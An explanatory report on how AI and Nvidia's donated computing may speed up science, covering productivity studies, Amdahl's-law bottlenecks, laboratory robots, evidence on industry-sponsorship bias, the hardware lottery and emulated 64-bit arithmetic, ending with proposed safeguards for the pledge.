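People can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 programmers on 246 tasks in software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI programming tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to want a measured baseline at Fermilab and Argonne.

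Scientists who use AI publish more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied about two million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They used a statistical test to find abstracts that AI had probably helped to write, then compared each author's output after their first such paper with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted AI. Output rose by about a third on the preprint site that physicists and computer scientists use, and by more than half on sites for biology and social science. Researchers in Asia gained the most, probably because AI helps people write in a second language.

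The quality of the extra papers is less certain. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in those written with it, so polished writing no longer helps editors spot good research. Scientists who adopted AI also cited a wider range of earlier work, which is a point in its favour. But the study measured writing, and writing up results faster doesn't necessarily speed up the experiments.

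The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also covers AI as a research method. It analysed 41.3 million natural science papers, from the early days of machine learning to current models. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

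The same study found that science as a whole became narrower. The researchers mapped papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, and found that papers that used AI covered 4.6 per cent less of the map than those that didn't. Scientists who built on the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with each other's work. A likely reason is that AI needs plenty of data, so it draws people towards questions for which the data already exists.

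AI probably caused only part of the threefold gap, because ambitious scientists with large laboratories may adopt new tools first and would have published more anyway. The narrowing of subjects is also small. If AI helps scientists produce far more good work on slightly fewer subjects, most people would accept the trade. But the loss would be serious if the neglected subjects included the next important one, which no one can tell from a count of topics.

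Promising ideas also have to work when tested. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a project idea from either a human expert or an AI model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas higher before the projects began, but once reviewers saw the results, ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's advantage disappeared. The model dates from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

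In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44 per cent more materials. The figure has been widely quoted, but MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

### Mathematics, theoretical physics and a lung drug

Most of these studies ended before AI's largest scientific successes. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year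 before. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

There are many more results like these. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A leading expert would need up to about a day for a typical one. The problems were well defined, so the test doesn't cover choosing what to calculate, which is a large part of a physicist's job. Even so, scientists who can get such calculations done for a few dollars can try many more ideas.

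Both fields suit AI because nobody has to wait for an experiment. A model can try a proof, find the mistake and start again within minutes, and a computer can check the final version.

Huang promised breakthroughs in "medicine, energy and materials", Constantin reported, and all three eventually require physical testing. One success in medicine came from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to choose a protein involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal, and then to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks the protein. The company had a compound ready for safety studies after about 18 months. Reaching that stage often takes three years or more.

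The drug then did well in a small trial. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was mainly meant to check safety, so a larger trial is needed to show how well the drug works. It was still an advance for AI to find both a new target and a molecule that appeared to help people.

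Insilico chose the compound in early 2021 and published the trial in June 2025. AI shortened the design stage, but the tests still took more than four years.

### Why faster computing may save only a quarter of the time

Suppose a team needs 100 weeks to develop a new battery material, and 30 of them go to computation. If Nvidia gives the team enough GPU time to do the computation ten times faster, that part takes three weeks. The rest of the work still takes 70 weeks, so the whole project takes 73 weeks, 27 per cent less than before.

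Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about computers in 1967. If computation takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* times as long as before. In this example, that is 0.7 + 0.03, or 0.73. Even with infinitely fast computers, the project would take 70 weeks, so the team could complete only 43 per cent more projects in a decade.

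The benefit depends heavily on the field. A theoretical physicist who spends 90 per cent of a project on computation would finish it 81 per cent sooner if computation ran ten times faster. An ecologist who counts insects in a forest and spends 5 per cent of a project on computation would save less than 5 per cent of the time. Nvidia's pledge consists of computing resources, staff and expertise, according to Buck's description in EconoTimes, so it should help the physicist far more.

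The calculation leaves out some benefits. Better simulations can reduce the number of experiments, because chemists who trust a computer's ranking can make 10 materials instead of 40. A team may also keep the project at 100 weeks and get a better result by using the extra computing to study the material in more detail. And scientists waiting for one experiment can work on another project, particularly if AI agents handle the routine parts.

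AI can also shorten work that a faster computer doesn't speed up, such as reading papers, planning experiments and writing reports, though cost may limit this for a while. AI models process text and other data in small pieces called tokens. Gil estimated that about 75 per cent of the tokens that the national laboratories' scientists and engineers use would have to come from open models to keep spending down.

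### Can robots shorten the rest?

Supporters of the Genesis Mission have a good reply to the bottleneck argument, which is to automate the laboratory too, as in the closed loop the White House wants. A robot can work at night and prepare several samples at once. The table divides up the remaining 70 weeks of the battery project and assumes robots make and test samples four times faster than people.

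| Stage | Weeks now | With computing ten times faster | With laboratory robots as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Making and testing samples | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Planning, reading and writing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Waiting for deliveries, instruments and approvals | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **73** | **43** |

With both improvements, the team could complete 2.3 times as many projects in the same period. If AI also halved the time spent on planning, reading and writing, each project would take 33 weeks and the team could complete three times as many. Productivity in this kind of research could therefore double within a decade, although the robots contribute more than the computing.

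Robots have already achieved more than a fourfold gain in some narrow tasks. *Flow-Driven Data Intensification to Accelerate Autonomous Inorganic Materials Discovery* (Delgado-Licona et al., 2025) describes a system built at North Carolina State University that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a moving stream of liquid. Most automated systems mix the ingredients, wait for the reaction to finish and then measure the result. This one continuously changes and measures the mixture, which produced at least ten times as much data as the earlier method.

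Making more samples doesn't always lead to more discoveries, however. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the software had predicted. The automated analysis of the robots' results was poor, and human chemists had to spend time finding the mistakes.

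Some delays will also remain no matter what a laboratory buys. Cells still need time to divide, and a trial that follows patients for a year can't finish sooner. Engineers can use heat to age a battery faster, but they still need some slower tests to check that the fast ones are accurate.

The Department of Energy is spending relatively little on robotics and automated research. It announced $30 million over three years for four test sites, or about $2.5 million a year for each. Together the sites will receive $10 million a year, a twentieth of the annual average of $200 million that Nvidia pledged, although the National Science Foundation is also paying for automated laboratories.

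## Does company funding change what scientists study?

Company funding changes what scientists study, usually by making some projects easier than others. Nvidia's published terms let it choose which projects get its computing, and the gift will make AI methods cheaper than most other research methods. No public document gives Nvidia the right to block criticism, but scientists who hope for more computing credits may still avoid criticizing the company.

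### How a donor can influence research

A company changes what scientists study most directly by choosing which projects to fund. Nvidia has published no rules for choosing its research partners, so it can pick a fusion simulation over a study of river ecology without explaining why.

DOE chooses the Genesis Mission awards, but companies influence those too, because a large team can't apply unless a company joins it. Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*, a guide for applicants, says that a partner without federal funding must still make a defined intellectual contribution, so a company can't just provide credits. This requirement probably improves collaboration, and it also gives the company a say in how the research is done.

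A donor can also make some methods cheaper. Suppose an ecologist could count insects by hand or train a model to recognise them in photographs. Credits pay for the model but not for field assistants, so the ecologist has a reason to choose photographs even if counting by hand would answer the question better. Free software can also favour some methods over others. In November 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron for Science, which combines an open AI model, a chemistry dataset and recipes for building research agents. Chemists who work with data will find it more useful than those who need a new spectrometer. These effects can occur under almost any terms of the pledge, even if nobody at Nvidia favours one project over another.

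It is harder to observe whether funding discourages criticism. A contract can let a donor approve papers before publication, or researchers may worry about losing support. In 2017 the American think tank New America, which Google had funded for years, parted with a team whose leader had praised a European antitrust fine against Google. New America and Google both denied that the company was behind the team's departure. Nvidia hasn't said whether recipients of its support may publish freely. It also hasn't said how they can get more support, which gives them a reason to be careful about criticizing the company.

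### The evidence from medicine

The best evidence on company sponsorship comes from medicine, because companies pay for many clinical trials and most reports name the funder. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

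| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show anything.

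Company-sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A careful reader of the methods could therefore miss the bias. The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* explained that sponsors can affect a study earlier, for example through how they frame the question or design the comparison. A company might test its drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats an older drug.

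More recent trials show a similar gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Bias may not explain all of the difference, since companies tend to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

That explanation works less well for milk and fruit juice. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of drinks. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

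### Do these findings apply to gifts of computing?

Findings about drug-company funding apply only partly to Nvidia's pledge, because drug companies control far more of the research they fund. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academics entered the data without the sponsor or its contractors in only one trial. A company that donates GPU time usually has no such role. Nvidia also has little reason to favor a particular result, since it earns the same whether a lithium material works or fails.

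Nvidia does care about the answer when research concerns its own products or interests, such as a comparison of its chips with AMD's, a test of its quantum software, or a study of export controls or data centres' electricity use. Donating computing for such work is much closer to a drug company funding a drug trial. There is less evidence from outside clinical research, but *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* calls the existing evidence on basic science "not reassuring".

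Studies of how funding affects the choice of research topics are more relevant to most of the pledge. Alice Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 of them in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. A drug company, for example, is more likely to fund a study of a pill than one of exercise, even if both studies would be honest.

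Scientists don't change subject easily. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers found that when the National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics, it took a substantial amount to move researchers even slightly from their usual work. Nvidia's credits are therefore unlikely to draw ecologists into quantum physics. They will probably have more effect on which existing groups can expand and which methods those groups use.

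### Industry's part in AI research

Companies already play a large part in AI research. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading conferences with a company co-author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

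Many professors who stay at universities have also received company funding. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the CVs of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received some from large technology companies. The study doesn't show that the money changed anyone's views.

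Some evidence suggests that companies' research interests differ from universities'. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which uses large neural networks and a lot of computing. They did less work on other AI methods and on AI's effects on society. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 conference papers and found that the industry-funded share grew from under 2 per cent in 2015 to over 11 per cent in 2020. The industry-funded papers were cited more often and increasingly cited one another.

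None of this proves that the money narrowed the field. Deep learning also attracted researchers because it worked, and companies may have funded the people who were already ahead.

### The hardware lottery

Even without donating anything, Nvidia can influence research through what its chips do well. In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

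Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at running them. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which need many simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works through its instructions mostly in order and waits for data from memory. The programming languages AI researchers favoured were also a problem, because they were suited to logical rules. GPUs later reduced the amount of hardware needed. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

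Hooker worried that chips designed for today's neural networks would hold back whatever comes next. Her example was capsule networks, which were meant to be better at recognizing objects from different angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are best at standard matrix multiplication.

Hooker acknowledged that it is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks might have disappointed people anyway. She also questioned whether making neural networks larger would keep improving them, and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that it did. Her history of the GPU is still a good warning, because almost everyone underrated neural networks for decades while the machines to run them didn't exist.

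### Why simulations need 64-bit numbers

Numerical precision is a good test of Hooker's idea because AI and traditional simulation need chips with different levels of precision. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has to round. The 64-bit format, known as double precision or FP64, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, and the 32-bit format keeps about seven. The 4-bit format that Nvidia's newest chips use for AI can represent only 15 different values, from −6 to 6.

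Small rounding errors can ruin a long simulation. Suppose an ocean model stores a temperature of 288 kelvin, or about 15°C, and the water warms by 0.00001 degrees at each step. Near 288, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so the computer rounds every sum back to 288. After a million steps the water should be ten degrees warmer, but the stored temperature hasn't changed. With 64-bit numbers, the temperature rises correctly. Programmers can work around this problem if they notice it.

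Neural networks tolerate much rougher numbers, since an output usually depends on thousands of values and small errors tend to cancel out. Chipmakers can fit many more low-precision units on a chip, so that is where Nvidia has put most of its effort. Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built* gives these speeds in teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second:

| Chip | Native 64-bit speed | 64-bit matrix multiplication |
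|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 34 | 67 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 40 | 150, with emulation |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 200, with emulation |
| AMD MI430X | 200 | Not announced |

Native 64-bit speed has barely changed in three generations of Nvidia chips. Rubin runs at 35,000 teraflops in 4-bit arithmetic but is more than 1,000 times slower in 64-bit, according to TechBriefly (2026). Some versions are far slower in 64-bit, such as the B300, a Blackwell chip aimed at AI, which has little more than one teraflop of native speed. A scientist with Nvidia credits should therefore ask which chip they cover. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes a concern that simulations which need 64-bit arithmetic will stop getting faster.

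### Can software replace the missing hardware?

Nvidia has responded by building 64-bit results out of low-precision calculations, much as people multiply large numbers on paper. To multiply 4,321 by 8,765, you can split the numbers into two-digit pieces (43 and 21, 87 and 65), multiply each piece of one by each piece of the other, shift the four products into the right places, and add them to get 37,873,565. The Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does this for whole matrices. It cuts each 64-bit number into slices small enough for the chip's AI units to multiply exactly, then adds up the products. A newer version works with the remainders left after dividing by several small numbers, and reconstructs the full answer from them.

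Nvidia has added the method to cuBLAS, its matrix library. "It's still FP64," Nvidia's Dan Ernst told reporters. For matrix multiplication, *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) reports accuracy indistinguishable from native 64-bit arithmetic, with less than 10 per cent extra work for the safety checks. In favourable cases the calculation ran 2.3 times faster on a data-centre Blackwell chip and 13.2 times faster on a workstation-class one that has little native 64-bit hardware.

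AMD's Nicholas Malaya raised several objections, Dataconomy reported. Emulation can falter on "ill-conditioned" problems, in which a tiny change in the input greatly changes the answer. These problems come up in materials science and combustion. Nvidia's version also didn't follow every rule of the international standard for such arithmetic, and it roughly doubled the memory the matrices need. AMD sells a rival chip, so it has an incentive to stress these faults, but they are specific enough for others to test.

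A larger limitation is that many simulations spend little time multiplying matrices. A weather model, for example, mostly updates each grid cell using values from neighbouring cells. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) covers 47 configurations of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks, and tests emulation on three current GPU designs. The researchers concluded that emulation is useful for some work, but that other work still needs substantial native 64-bit hardware. In *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025), which is more favourable to emulation, the researchers expect it to ease the problem only "to some extent".

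There is a hardware lottery here, but it has been mild so far. A chemist whose program multiplies large matrices may gain from the new chips, while a colleague who simulates flames gets little from each new generation and may be tempted to train an AI model instead. Adapting to the hardware isn't always a loss. In 2021 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved its forecasts from 64-bit to mostly 32-bit arithmetic without making them worse, and used the computing time it saved to run a more detailed model.

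Public laboratories also have some power over chip design because they buy the machines, power that a university receiving free GPU time lacks. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) advertised the native 64-bit performance of its Vera Rubin systems and named Los Alamos and two other public computing centres as customers.

### The case for company funding

Open publication and peer review are good protections against wrong answers but much weaker ones against a skewed choice of questions. If Nvidia's recipients publish their data and code, others can check the results regardless of who paid for the computing, and peer reviewers can catch errors too. But reviewers never see the projects that didn't get GPUs, and many of the sponsored drug trials had also passed peer review.

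Competition among donors helps more. AMD has publicised the weaknesses of Nvidia's emulation and is building a chip, the MI430X, for scientists who need native precision. AMD projects that it will have 8.7 times Rubin's 64-bit speed when it arrives in 2027, well above the sixfold lead in the earlier figures. A group that simulates combustion could apply to AMD if Nvidia's machines don't suit it. But all the donors sell computing, chips or AI, so none has much reason to pay for a research ship.

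Government funding also influences what scientists study. DOE chose the Genesis Mission's 26 challenges, and the White House wants political appointees to have more control over grants. A scientist whose idea is out of favour in Washington may welcome another source of funding. Researchers are best protected from a company's influence when they can turn down its support and still do their work.

### Safeguards that outsiders could check

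Nvidia could reduce most of these risks without spending more. By early December 2026 it had not publicly adopted any of the following for the pledge:

| Safeguard | What to check |
|---|---|
| Independent allocation | Published criteria, reviewers without ties to Nvidia, and success rates by field |
| Credits that work on any vendor's hardware | Whether recipients may spend them on AMD's or Google's chips |
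| Public reporting of awards | Recipient, subject, chip model, hours delivered and stated value |
| Freedom to publish | A standard contract that gives Nvidia no power to approve or delay papers |
| Separate funding for tests of Nvidia's products | Funding statements in the published papers |

Independent programmes already allocate time on public supercomputers. ACCESS, which is backed by the National Science Foundation, accepts requests from US researchers in any field, whatever their source of funding. Reviewers judge each request against set criteria and examine large requests more closely. Nvidia could give a block of GPU time to such a programme and let it choose the users.

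Nvidia's earlier gift to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource came close to this, since researchers apply to the public programme. The pilot has supported more than 700 projects, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. But the form of the gift still affects who can use it. Nvidia's allocations start at four DGX computers for a month, or about 23,000 GPU-hours. That suits a team training a model much better than it suits a chemist who needs one GPU for an afternoon. A fair programme would also offer small awards.

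Reporting would take little extra work, because Nvidia has to track the hours anyway. The Genesis Mission Consortium could publish the list, since DOE gave it the job of tracking projects' success, according to MeriTalk.

Nvidia is least likely to accept credits that work on any vendor's hardware, because it would be paying for time on AMD's chips. The Consortium could get a similar result by pooling the companies' pledges. Scientists would apply once, reviewers would judge the science, and each successful group would choose the machine that suits its problem.
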